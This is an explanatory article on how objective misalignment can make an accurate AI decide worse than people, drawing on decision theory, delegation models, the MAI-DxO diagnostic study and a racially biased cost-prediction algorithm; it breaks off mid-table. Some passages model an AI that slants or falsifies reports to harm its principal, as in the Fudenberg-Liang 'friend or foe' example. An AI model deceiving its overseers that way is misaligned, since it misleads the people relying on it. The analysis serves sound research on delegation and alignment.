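# Why a more accurate AI can make worse decisions than people when its objective departs from human values and norms

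## What is the difference between predicting well and deciding well?

Hospitals, courts and other institutions use AI systems to estimate facts that nobody can yet observe, such as whether a shadow on an X-ray is pneumonia or whether a defendant will miss a court date. Researchers usually judge these systems by their accuracy, meaning how closely the predictions match the data they are scored against, and on a growing number of tasks the systems are more accurate than trained people. But a doctor must still use the estimate to decide whether to treat or wait, and a judge to decide whether to detain or release the defendant. How much a gain in accuracy improves these decisions depends heavily on what the designers set the system to do.

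A decision depends on beliefs about the facts, a judgment of what each possible result is worth, and rules about what may be done to people to achieve it. A system with more accurate beliefs can therefore choose worse than a person if its objective differs from the values or norms that its use must respect. Researchers call that difference misalignment. A choice can also be worse by one measure and better by another, as when it harms patients' health but helps a hospital's budget. This does not mean that people generally decide better, because their forecasts are often poor and their own aims can be wrong too. When a system's objective is right, or close enough, the more accurate system will usually make better decisions.

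### Prediction, payoff and action

The simplest kind of decision involves one yes-or-no fact and one yes-or-no action. For example, a patient has pneumonia or does not, and the doctor treats or does not. The prediction is the probability, q, that the patient has pneumonia. The payoffs are how good or bad the decision maker considers each possible result. We set the payoff of both correct results (treating the sick and leaving the healthy alone) to zero. A false alarm, or false positive, is worse than a correct result by c_FP, and a miss, or false negative, is worse by c_FN.

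If the doctor treats, the only possible error is a false alarm. It happens with probability 1 − q, so the expected cost of treating is (1 − q) × c_FP. If the doctor waits, the only possible error is a miss, with an expected cost of q × c_FN. Treating is the cheaper course when (1 − q) × c_FP is less than q × c_FN, which rearranges to

q > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The right-hand side is the threshold, the predicted probability above which one should act. When the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. When a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, it falls to 1/21, or about 4.8%. A doctor using that lower threshold is right to treat patients with a 10% chance of pneumonia, even though about nine in ten of them don't have it.

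A prediction doesn't include how bad a miss or a false alarm would be. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb call the work of determining this "judgment". In their model, a decision maker chooses between a safe action, which has the same payoff whatever happens, and a risky one, whose payoff depends on the state of the world. Working out the risky action's payoff takes effort for every state. As long as judgment is not too difficult, it complements prediction, because better forecasts make it more worthwhile to know what one wants. When there are very many possible states, the effect of better prediction on the importance of judgment depends heavily on whether it allows a machine to decide alone. A machine that decides alone still needs payoffs, and a designer who leaves its probability cutoff at 50% has supplied them by treating a miss and a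 false alarm as equally bad.

### A thousand cases

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 cases are positive, and an AI system and a person each decide which cases to act on.

| | AI system | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases caught | 60 | 90 |
| Positive cases missed | 40 | 10 |
| False alarms | 10 | 150 |
| Negative cases left alone | 890 | 750 |
| Share correct | 95% | 84% |
| Cost if a miss costs 20 and a false alarm 1 | 810 | 350 |

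The AI is right in 95% of cases and the person in 84%, but a rule of never acting would also beat the person, at 90%. If a miss is counted as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the person does better than the AI. The AI's 40 misses and 10 false alarms then add up to 810, compared with 350 for the person's 10 misses and 150 false alarms.

Whether the AI or the person decides better depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Suppose a miss is as bad as r false alarms. The AI's errors are then as bad as 40r + 10 false alarms, and the person's are as bad as 10r + 150. These are equal when r is 14/3, or about 4.7. The person decides better when r is higher than that, and the AI when it is lower. If the condition is a mild rash and the treatment is toxic, one should prefer the AI; for early sepsis, probably the person. More data about the 1,000 cases would not settle a disagreement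 over r, because it is a disagreement about values. But the parties don't need to agree on an exact figure, only on whether r is above or below 4.7.

Medical statisticians often score decisions by a quantity called net benefit:

TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p),

where TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives, n the number of cases and p the threshold. The fraction p/(1 − p) equals c_FP/c_FN, so it converts false alarms into the currency of caught cases. At a threshold of 1/21 it is 1/20. The AI scores 0.060 − 0.010 × 0.05 = 0.0595, and the person 0.090 − 0.150 × 0.05 = 0.0825. In other words, the person's decisions are worth as much as catching 82.5 positive cases per thousand with no false alarms at all, and the AI's as much as catching 59.5. Never acting scores zero. Acting on all 1,000 cases scores 0.055, so at these prices a system that is right 95% of the time barely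 improves on treating everybody.

### What lies behind the flags

So far the AI's output has been only yes or no. Most such systems produce a probability, which somebody turns into a flag using a cutoff. If the cutoff here was 50%, two quite different systems could have produced the same row of results.

The first example is a fine-grained system that gives 70 cases a probability of 86%, another 120 cases 30%, and the remaining 810 about 0.5%. These groups contain 60, 36 and 4 positives respectively, so the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, a property statisticians call calibration. With a 50% cutoff, the system flags only the 70 cases, and its errors have a total cost of 810. If the cutoff is lowered to 4.8%, as the threshold rule requires, the system flags 190 cases. It then catches 96 of the 100 positives and raises 94 false alarms, at a total cost of 174, which is half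 the person's cost. Its share correct falls from 95% to 90.2%, so anyone tuning it by that measure would undo the improvement.

A coarser system might assign a probability of 86% to the same 70 cases and 4.3% to the other 930. It is also calibrated, since 40 of the 930 are positive. But 4.3% is below the threshold, and a cutoff low enough to include those cases would flag every case, for a total loss of 900. The lowest loss the coarse system can achieve with any cutoff is 810.

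A common measure called AUC (area under the curve) does distinguish the two systems. It is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. The fine-grained system has an AUC of 0.95, the coarse one 0.79, and the person's yes-or-no calls 0.87. By AUC, then, the person predicted better than the coarse system, which was more accurate only in the share of cases it got right. The fine-grained system was better than the person on both measures but still made worse decisions until someone moved the cutoff. Claims that a machine is more accurate than people should therefore name the measure.

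AUC also misses some errors, because it depends only on the order of the cases. Dividing every probability of the fine-grained system by ten leaves its AUC at 0.95, but the 120 cases at 30% drop to 3%, below the threshold, and 36 sick people go untreated. An analyst who has outcome data can correct the probabilities by comparing them with observed frequencies.

### Where misalignment enters

A misplaced decision threshold is the mildest form of misalignment. The system estimates the right thing, but whoever set the threshold misjudged how serious each kind of error is, or never considered it. If the probabilities are calibrated and fine-grained enough, changing the threshold fixes the problem without retraining the model.

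A wrong target is harder to fix than a wrong cutoff. Designers often cannot measure the true goal, such as health or public safety, so they train the system to predict a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. The system may predict the proxy excellently and with perfect calibration, yet still rank cases in the wrong order for the true goal. Moving the cutoff changes how many cases are selected but not their order. For example, if two patients have the same predicted medical bills but one is much sicker, they receive the same score, and any rule that uses only the score must treat them alike. Fixing this requires new data about the true goal, unless the proxy rises and falls with the goal, in which case the order is already right and a new cutoff is enough. A decision maker may also care about something the prediction leaves out entirely, and changing the cutoff cannot account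 for it.

Decisions are also subject to norms, which are shared or legal standards for how to make a decision or what it may do to people. A court may have to ignore certain evidence even though it improves the forecast, or hear the defendant before ruling. One can try to include such a norm in the system's objective as a very large penalty. Many people would object that the norm should not be weighed against other goals, and that high accuracy does not justify skipping the hearing.

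### Preferences during training or afterwards

Suppose a hospital decides that missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Its engineers can build that ratio into the loss function, the penalty that training reduces, so that errors on pneumonia cases count 99 times as much. Or they can train the model without those weights, then flag every patient whose predicted probability of pneumonia is above 1%.

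In theory, the two routes lead to the same decisions. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) works through this for log loss, a standard penalty based on the logarithm of the probability the model gave the true answer. If positive cases have weight w_1 and negative cases have weight w_0, a model whose evidence supports a probability q minimizes its expected loss by reporting w_1 q / (w_1 q + w_0 (1 − q)). Applying a 50% threshold to the reported probability is equivalent to applying a threshold of w_0/(w_0 + w_1) to q, which is the right threshold if the weights match the costs of errors.

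But the loss function also affects what the model learns. At 99 to 1, a true probability of 10% is reported as 92%, and 50% as 99%. When nearly every report is close to 100%, learning to distinguish a 10% case from a 50% one reduces the loss very little. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on chest X-rays. It compared two versions of the same neural network, one trained with the 99-to-1 weights and one trained without them, whose predictions were adjusted afterwards. Both were scored by the weighted standard. For pneumonia, averaged over five runs, the model trained without the weights had a 6.96% lower weighted loss, and its final classifications were worth 5.82% more by the human's own payoffs. For an enlarged heart and for infiltration (a hazy area in the lung), the two methods' classifications were worth the same, although training without the weights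 still gave the lower loss.

Gans generalises the finding. Under certain conditions, training a model without preferences and applying them afterwards is at least as good as building them in, for every decision problem in which the user maximises expected payoff. The training loss should be a strictly proper scoring rule, which a model minimises only by reporting its true probability. Squared error is one such rule. If the evidence supports 30%, reporting 30% gives the lowest expected error. The proof works because a user can always combine fine-grained probabilities into groups but cannot recover them from the groups. In the thousand cases, weights that merged the 30% and 0.5% groups into a single 4.3% group would raise the lowest achievable cost from 174 to 810.

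The theorem depends on several conditions, some of them demanding. The outcome must be a yes-or-no fact, and learning extra information must take the model more resources. Building in preferences must lower the reward for becoming more informative, and it must be possible to rank the two trained models by informativeness, which is not true of every pair. For class weights of the kind Autor and colleagues used, Gans shows that the condition on rewards holds across all probabilities only if neither weight exceeds 1, on a scale where unweighted training sets both at 1. Engineers commonly use larger weights and then have to check the condition case by case, because weighting could in principle make a model more informative. For the most common practice, then, the theorem gives a reason to expect the X-ray result, but much of the evidence must still come from the experiments.

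The theorem also assumes that users apply the best rule without effort, which people do not always manage. Gans cites a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists received AI probabilities they knew were well calibrated, yet often overrode confident ones with their own less accurate assessments. Gans therefore adds a penalty for attention that grows with the amount of information a user has to process. Building preferences into the model is then better when the attention it saves is worth more than the decision value it loses. This reversal depends on users having to use the tool's output as given. A designer can often save attention without discarding information by keeping the unweighted model and showing the doctor a few risk bands or a plain recommendation.

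All of this concerns the prices of errors about the right outcome. If the model predicts the wrong outcome, neither route will help.

### What a diagnostic score settles

These distinctions apply to a recent claim that an AI system diagnoses more accurately than doctors. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which has a language model play a panel of doctors who question a simulated patient, order tests and settle on a diagnosis. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that it was right on 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On 325 emergency department cases, it scored 80.3% against 46.8%.

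These scores are more closely tied to decisions than most accuracy figures are. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), the preprint that introduced the benchmark, a second language model graded each diagnosis on a five-point scale that physicians had written. A diagnosis counted as correct if it scored at least four, the level at which the patient's treatment would be largely the same as with the correct diagnosis. Choosing medical tests also involves a series of decisions, and in the *Science* study the tests MAI-DxO chose cost an estimated one-third to one-half as much as those the physicians chose.

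The system's lead on the hard cases is also too large for modest differences in stakes to offset. Even if the physicians had solved every case the system missed, about 17% of the total, the system would have solved another 64% or so that the physicians missed. For the physicians to do better overall once stakes are counted, the cases only they solved would have to matter at least 3.8 times as much, on average, as those only the system solved. The share of cases solved can't rule this out, because it gives a treatable cancer the same weight as a rare incurable disease, but it would take an unusual pattern of errors.

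The larger gap is in the evidence on false alarms. None of the journal patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would find disease where there was none. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026), the emergency cases came from admitted patients who had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis on file. People whom a doctor would rightly send home are missing from both sets, though they make up a large part of the waiting room in ordinary practice. Without them, we cannot fill in the false-alarm row of a table like the one above or compute a net benefit for screening ordinary patients. The scoring standard was also imperfect, since clinicians who reviewed 71 of the emergency cases corrected the reference diagnosis in 13.

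The preprint used the price of tests as a rough stand-in for other burdens, such as invasiveness and delay, but a cheap test can still be painful or slow. Nobody in the study followed a patient through treatment. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that the comparison also left out the specialists and hospital teams who usually handle such cases. The same article notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 78.9% on the hard cases with only a short prompt. Most of the lead over physicians therefore came from the underlying model. The simulated panel added about four points and cut the estimated cost of tests by roughly $3,000 a case.

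Lapid reports in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* that Microsoft's next step is a trial with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The researchers will test how well the tool sorts patients in emergency waiting rooms by urgency. Making a heart attack patient wait is a much worse error than seeing someone with a sprained ankle too soon. The researchers plan to compare the tool's recommendations with doctors' decisions, which will measure agreement with doctors but not whether patients fare better.

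## How much misalignment can better information make up for?

Suppose a doctor and an AI system each choose the dose of a drug. Every patient has an ideal dose, and the harm grows with the square of the distance from it, so a dose two units off does four times as much harm as a dose one unit off. The doctor aims at the ideal dose but often misjudges patients, with an error variance (the average squared error) of 4. The AI judges patients better, with an error variance of 1, but its designers gave it a slightly wrong objective, and it aims b units away from the ideal. The doctor's average loss is 4. The AI's is

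1 + b².

The AI therefore doses better only when b² is below 3, which means a bias of less than about 1.73 in either direction.

Perfect information would remove the 1 and leave the b². The AI could then afford a bias of up to 2, which is not much more than before. Extra accuracy never hurts in this model, but it does nothing about the bias, and beyond a bias of 2 no amount of accuracy is enough. (A flawed objective that does more harm the harder a system optimises it needs a different model.)

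Doctors can be biased too, for instance if fear of lawsuits makes them too cautious. A doctor who aims c units off loses 4 + c², so the AI does better whenever b² is less than 3 + c². If c is 2, the AI does better as long as it aims less than about 2.65 units off.

If the hospital knows b, and b is the same for every patient, it can subtract b from the AI's dose and lose only 1. The trade-off matters when the hospital doesn't know the bias, or when the AI acts before anyone can correct the dose. If the bias is unknown, the AI's expected loss is 1 plus the average of b². Suppose there is a 90% chance that b is 0 and a 10% chance that it is 6. The average of b² is then 3.6, and the expected loss is 4.6. The hospital should keep the doctor, even though the AI is probably perfectly aligned. This is partly because squaring makes one large error count as much as many small ones.

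### Authority and advice

Economists studied this trade-off in companies long before they applied it to AI. They call the person who needs a decision the principal, and the one who may make it on the principal's behalf the agent. Delegation means handing the decision to the agent. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager who knows little about the options will usually approve whatever a better informed subordinate proposes, if their aims are similar enough. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority, as an algorithm may when a judge is free to override it but rarely does.

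In their model, the principal's favourite project is worth B to her and the agent's favourite is worth αB to her. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how well his choice serves her. She learns what all the projects are worth with probability E, and he does with probability e. Choosing blindly is worse for both than doing nothing. If he has formal authority, he picks his own favourite when he is informed and otherwise accepts her suggestion, so before the costs of investigating she expects

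eαB + (1 − e)EB.

When E is greater than α, the principal's expected payoff from delegating falls as e rises. For example, if α is 0.6 and E is 0.8, an agent who always knows the projects gives her 0.6B, and one who never does gives her 0.8B. Here, unlike in the dosing model, better information can make a misaligned agent worse for the principal, because an informed agent stops taking her suggestions. If she keeps formal authority, she expects EB + (1 − E)eαB, and for any given E his knowledge can only help her. The reason to delegate anyway is that an agent whom nobody can overrule has more reason to investigate, although the principal loses control over the decision.

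Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) compares delegating a decision with asking for advice. An adviser with different aims has a reason to slant his report, and a principal who expects this cannot recover everything he knows. Dessein shows that she should delegate the decision to him as long as the conflict of aims is not too large relative to her uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually leaves her worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

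How far this applies to AI depends on whether the system slants its reports. If it reports honest probabilities, a person can keep the decision and weigh them by the right payoffs, which is better than either of Dessein's options. An AI agent that slants what it tells people to serve its own goal is much closer to Dessein's adviser.

### Delegating every decision, or only some

In Dessein's model, the principal knows the agent's bias. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines when a principal should delegate to an agent despite being unsure of both its values and its beliefs.

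They start with an agent that shares the principal's values and differs only in what it believes. For this case they take over a result from Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*. A principal totally trusts an agent if, whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity X to be at least t, she expects it to be at least t as well:

E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every X and every t,

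where E_π is her expectation and E(X) is the agent's. The theorem is that she should be willing to let the agent make any decision whatsoever if and only if she totally trusts it.

Total trust doesn't require the agent to be certain. Suppose the world is in one of two equally likely states. When the first is the true state, the agent gives it a probability of 80%, and when the second is, the agent gives it 90%. The principal must bet on one state, winning 1 if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong. She expects to break even if she chooses on her own. The agent always gives the true state the higher probability, so she is certain to win 1 if she delegates the choice.

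Once values can differ, the condition becomes much harder to meet. Herrmann and colleagues prove that the principal should delegate every decision to the agent only if, after learning its beliefs and values, she would find that it shares all her strict preferences between actions. Suppose that, in some circumstances, she would prefer action a to action b and the agent would prefer b. One can then construct a choice between two options that amount to a and b in those circumstances and have identical results in all others. The agent would pick the option that amounts to b, so she would do better to choose for herself. The proof requires a set of actions rich enough to contain such options and an agent that is certain of its own beliefs and values.

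This test is very strict because the agent has to pass it for each possible decision separately. An agent that fails in a few odd cases could still do better than the principal over all her decisions. So the theorem shows only that a misaligned agent will be the wrong choice for some possible decision, not that delegating a large bundle of decisions must be a mistake.

When the range of possible decisions is narrow, the principal can tolerate considerable disagreement with the agent. In one of the paper's examples, she thinks rain is 50% likely and will face a bet that pays 1 − x if it rains and loses x if it doesn't. She doesn't yet know x. The agent shares her values and will estimate the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%. She thinks it is so underconfident that rain is certain if its estimate is 60% and impossible if its estimate is 40%. If x is 0.9 and the estimate is 60%, she would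 want to take the bet, but the agent would refuse it. She should still delegate, because without the agent's information she would have refused that bet too. When x is between 0.4 and 0.6, she expects the agent to take exactly the bets that win, and at other values of x it makes the same choice she would have made without its information. The disagreement here is about beliefs, but differences in values can be harmless for the same reason.

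### Opening boxes

Herrmann and colleagues also work through some small gambles, in which Alice is the principal and Bob is the agent. In one, a box contains −5, 3 or 8, with equal probability. Whoever decides can open the box, which gives Alice the amount inside, or leave it shut, which gives her nothing. Alice would open it and get 2.00 on average.

Bob has an advantage because he first looks into a different box, which rules out one of the three amounts. If he shared Alice's aims, he would leave the box shut only after ruling out the 8, since the remaining amounts, −5 and 3, average −1. Alice would then expect 14/6, or about 2.33.

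But Bob's payoffs differ from Alice's. Half the time he gets 4 more than she does from an open box, and half the time he gets 3 less. When he gets 4 more, he opens every box regardless of his information, and Alice expects 2.00. When he gets 3 less, he opens a box only if he has ruled out the −5, and she expects 11/6, or about 1.83. Her overall expected payoff is 23/12, or about 1.92. His information adds 0.33 to her expected payoff, but his misalignment reduces it by 0.42, so she should open the box herself. The paper reaches the same conclusion by a scoring method, although its total for Bob's gains omits two entries from its table.

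A slightly misaligned Bob would have done her no harm. After he looks, the average of the two remaining amounts is 5.5, 1.5 or −1, and he only has to decide whether it is above zero. Any shift in his payoffs between −1.5 and +1 leaves all three decisions unchanged. In the dosing model any bias does some harm, because the dose can be slightly wrong, whereas in a decision between two options bias does harm only when it is large enough to change the choice.

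In a second example, Alice should delegate. The box now contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225. The average is −$12.50, so Alice would leave it shut and get nothing. Bob again rules out one amount, but he values money by the square root of its size, so −$400 counts as −20 and $225 as 15. He opens the box after ruling out −$400, as Alice would want. He also opens it after ruling out $25, because the remaining amounts count as −20, 10 and 15, which add up to 5. This is a mistake for Alice, because those three amounts average −$25.

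| Alice's expected payoff | She decides | Bob decides, with her aims | Bob decides, with his own aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| First box | 2.00 | 2.33 | 1.92 |
| Second box | 0 | 29.2 | 22.9 |

Bob's mistake costs Alice about $6, but his information is worth about $29. If he has ruled out the 100, his expected utility from opening the box is exactly zero, and the table assumes he leaves it shut. If he opened it, Alice would still expect $10.40. Her protection from the large loss comes entirely from Bob's look at the other box. Herrmann and colleagues credit his aversion to risk, but his square-root utility makes him weigh the $400 loss too lightly, because it shrinks the $400 more than the smaller amounts. The paper also recommends delegating even though Alice pays Bob a $50 fee, which is more than his help is worth to her.

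### Which decisions an agent gets into

So far Alice and Bob have faced the same box. In practice, an AI system may be able to act where a person cannot, for example by trading in markets that move too fast for people. Herrmann and colleagues define an agent's reach as the set of decisions it can get into.

In their example, Alice has access to three boxes, with average payoffs of 2, 0 and −1.67. Bob has access to those three and two more, with average payoffs of 2.5 and 5. He knows no more than she does and has the same values, and both open any box whose average is at least zero. If each faces one of their own boxes at random, Alice expects 0.67 and Bob 1.90. She could pay him up to 1.23 each time and still come out ahead, so his access to more boxes can make up for a misaligned interest in her money. In the extreme case, Bob's worst option is better than Alice's best, and she gains even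 if he is trying to harm her.

Greater reach can also make things worse. If Bob's two extra boxes had been best left shut, he would have spent two-fifths of his time on worthless boxes and averaged 0.40. Outside such examples, an agent can't always walk away without loss. Herrmann and colleagues mention high-stakes automated negotiations, and sophisticated manipulation techniques that people don't have. Even a well-aligned agent could leave its principal worse off if it regularly got into situations she would never have faced.

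### An agent that may be hostile

Bob's aims differ from Alice's, but he isn't trying to harm her. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider a designer who doesn't know whether an AI's objective is to help or to do as much damage as possible. A risky treatment works for 40% of patients. Treating one of them is worth 1, treating anyone else is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. A designer who knows only the 40% figure should treat nobody, because treating a patient is worth −0.2 on average.

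Now the designer lets the AI see a trait that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how the trait relates to the treatment's success. In the best case, the smaller group is exactly the patients who benefit, and the AI reports this. The designer treats them and gains 0.4 per patient in the population. In the worst case, the smaller group is again exactly the patients who benefit, but the AI reports that the treatment works for two-thirds of the larger group and none of the smaller one. This fits the 40% overall success rate the designer already knows, because two-thirds of 60% is 40%. The designer treats the whole larger group and loses 0.6 per patient in the population. If these were the only two possibilities, the designer would have to be more than 60% sure of the AI's alignment before showing it the trait.

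More information therefore increases both the good a friendly AI can do and the harm a hostile one can do. Checking the AI's reports against known averages does not remove the danger, but the designer can limit how many patients a report can affect. If only 25% of patients need treatment and the AI sees a trait that singles out 1% of them, it can cause wrong treatment for at most that 1%, and it can help at most the same 1%. Accuracy and harm are linked in this model because the AI is malicious and knows everything, a worst case that Fudenberg and Liang chose partly because it simplifies the math. An AI with a carelessly chosen objective would rarely tell the most damaging lie possible.

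### Do AI systems have stable values?

Herrmann and colleagues assume that the principal and the agent both maximise expected utility. That means each has a consistent set of probabilities and a fixed scale of values, and always takes the option with the highest average value. They concede that this is rarely true. A neural network may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or choose differently when someone rewords the question.

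They defend the assumption by arguing that if broad delegation requires near-perfect alignment even for ideal agents whose workings are clear, opaque systems can only make delegation harder. This is a reasonable defence of the theorem about delegating every decision, but it doesn't support the more encouraging results in the same way. Alice can rely on Bob with the second box because she knows how he values money and so can work out what he will do. If his values changed with the wording of the question, her calculation might be worthless.

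She could still judge Bob by his record, since the expected payoffs in the table depend only on what he does in each situation, not on why he does it. Herrmann and colleagues ran simulations in which the principal repeatedly chooses between acting and delegating, using a standard learning algorithm to find out which has the higher payoff. The algorithm settled on the right choice as long as payoffs didn't vary too much. But a record is a guide only to similar cases, and Herrmann and colleagues warn that learning by trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise.

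### When the AI is the better aligned party

Sometimes the person, rather than the AI, has the wrong objective. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, give the examples of a truck driver who takes a detour to have lunch in a friend's town and a hiring manager who discriminates by race or gender. They adapt Aghion and Tirole's model to a company that must give the final decision to such an employee or to an AI. The AI finds the company's best project with probability E. The employee finds his own favourite project with probability e, which depends on how hard he looks. His favourite is worth a fraction α of the best project's value to the company.

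If the employee's effort were fixed, the AI should always have the final decision. Who decides matters only when both have found something, and then the AI's choice is better for the company. But people make less effort when the AI will probably overrule them, so a company that needs their effort may do better to let them decide. When E is at least α, the AI should still decide, because no amount of extra effort makes up for the employee's different aims.

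The employee's effort can fall so much that the company does worse with an AI than without one. Take the paper's special case, in which extra effort becomes steadily harder, and let α be 0.8. Without an AI, the employee always finds a project, and the company gets 0.8 of the best possible value. If the company gives the final decision to an AI that finds the best project half the time, the employee looks half as hard. The company then gets 0.5 from the AI's successes and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2 from the employee's projects, or 0.7 in total. In this case, the AI has to succeed more than 75% of the time to be better than no AI.

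Under some conditions, the company would even want a less reliable AI than it could build, or one biased against the employee's interests, to keep him working. These results depend on how strongly people respond to being overruled, which the paper assumes rather than measures. But they show that a perfectly aligned AI can make an organisation's decisions worse through its effect on the people who work with it.

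### How well people judge an AI's alignment

To use any of these models, the principal needs some idea of how far the AI's choices would differ from her own. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports an online experiment from January 2025 that tested how well people can judge this. The researchers asked 300 people in the United States to make nine decisions for small amounts of money, such as how much to wager on a risky bet and how much to share with a stranger. For the same nine problems and one new one, participants then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose, on average, when told to act for a busy user. They earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the true answer. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had answer without reasoning first.

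| | People's own choice | Their prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens wagered, of 100, at a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens given to a stranger, of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

He and colleagues measured accuracy on a scale where 0 means the average prediction matched what people chose and 1 means it matched what the AI chose. The scores for the nine problems ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so people on average predicted at most a fifth of the gap between human choices and the AI's.

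Individuals also assumed that the AI would share their own tastes. On average, someone who wagered 10 tokens more than the mean predicted a wager about 3.7 tokens higher for the AI. Across the nine problems, this effect ranged from 1.5 to 4.9 for every 10. Generous people also predicted more generosity from the AI in the problem they hadn't seen before, so they weren't just repeating an earlier answer. Regular users of generative AI predicted no better than others. In September 2025, the researchers asked 300 new participants to predict other people's choices instead. These participants projected their own tastes to a similar degree, but their average predictions were much more accurate.

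GPT-4o is an old model, and the average gap may be quite different for current ones. Even for models of that time, a few predictions were closer to the AI's choices than to people's. He and colleagues expect people's tendency to project their own tastes onto AI to last longer. If people with different tastes each expect the same model to choose as they would, most of them must be wrong, however well aligned the model is.

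None of the participants had to delegate anything, so the consequences for delegation come from a model by He and colleagues that uses squared loss. In that model, people who underestimate an AI's bias delegate too much, and a better aligned AI can leave them worse off. Suppose users lose 1 on average when they decide a case without looking into it, and they believe the AI's bias is a fifth of its true size. If the true bias is 5.5, they think it is 1.1 and expect a loss of 1.21 (1.1 squared), so they don't use the AI. If its developers then reduce the bias to 4.5, users expect a loss of only 0.81, and they delegate whenever they expect to lose more than that by looking into the case themselves. Their true loss each time they delegate is 20.25, and they would have used neither version if they had known the real bias.

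## How can a better prediction of a proxy be a worse guide to the real goal?

In the dosing example, the AI's target was off by a fixed amount, and the cause did not affect the result. Often the cause is that designers trained the AI on a proxy, such as medical bills in place of medical need, or arrests in place of crimes. The recorded answers that a model learns from are its labels. When the labels differ systematically from the true goal, the data have label bias, and a model that fits the labels more closely also reproduces the bias more closely.

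### A score built on medical bills

Many hospitals in the United States run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to find the patients with the greatest needs. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. Unusually for outside researchers, they had the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective, along with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

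The tool used the previous year's insurance claims to predict what each patient's care would cost in the coming year. The claims data included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. The tool did not use race. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically put forward for the programme. For other patients above the 55th percentile, doctors received some background information and considered whether to enrol them.

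There were sensible reasons to predict cost. Sicker people generally need and receive more care, and insurers record spending to the dollar, whereas health has no single agreed measure. The programmes also exist partly to save money. The Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used tools of this kind by how well they predicted cost.

Black and white patients with similar scores from the tool went on to have similar costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. A check of whether the scores were calibrated on cost would therefore have found no problem.

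Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and anaemia, and worse kidney function.

The two findings fit together because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Care for a Black patient cost $1,801 less a year on average than care for a White patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but people can still lack transport, time off work or child care, and some distrust doctors or get worse treatment from them. Less of the spending on Black patients went to specialists and planned surgery, and more went to emergency visits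 and dialysis.

Better forecasting would not have helped, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose each chronic condition adds $2,000 to a patient's annual costs, and Black patients cost $1,800 less at every level of illness. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with 4.9 will then both cost $8,000, so a perfect forecast of cost gives them the same score. A cruder forecast adds random errors to both scores, but removing those errors does not close the gap of 0.9 conditions, just as bias remained in the dosing model when the AI had perfect information.

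Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below it, until the Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A new algorithm is unlikely to achieve the whole increase, because the simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which can't be known in advance.

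A further experiment shows more clearly what a new algorithm could achieve. The researchers trained three models in the same way but on different labels. The results below are for the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
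| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the target from total cost to chronic conditions makes the model about a quarter worse at finding expensive patients but about 40% better at finding illness. That is an improvement given the tool's stated purpose, which was to find people with complex health needs. Even a hospital that mainly wanted to save money might prefer to predict avoidable cost rather than total cost, because these programmes work mainly by preventing crises and increase spending on things like primary care.

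### Did the doctors choose better?

Doctors had a large say in who joined the programme, so the people actually enrolled, 1.3% of the sample, provide a human baseline. Obermeyer and colleagues compared them with groups of the same size that four simple rules would have selected.

| How patients get in | Share of all active chronic conditions | Share of all costs | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
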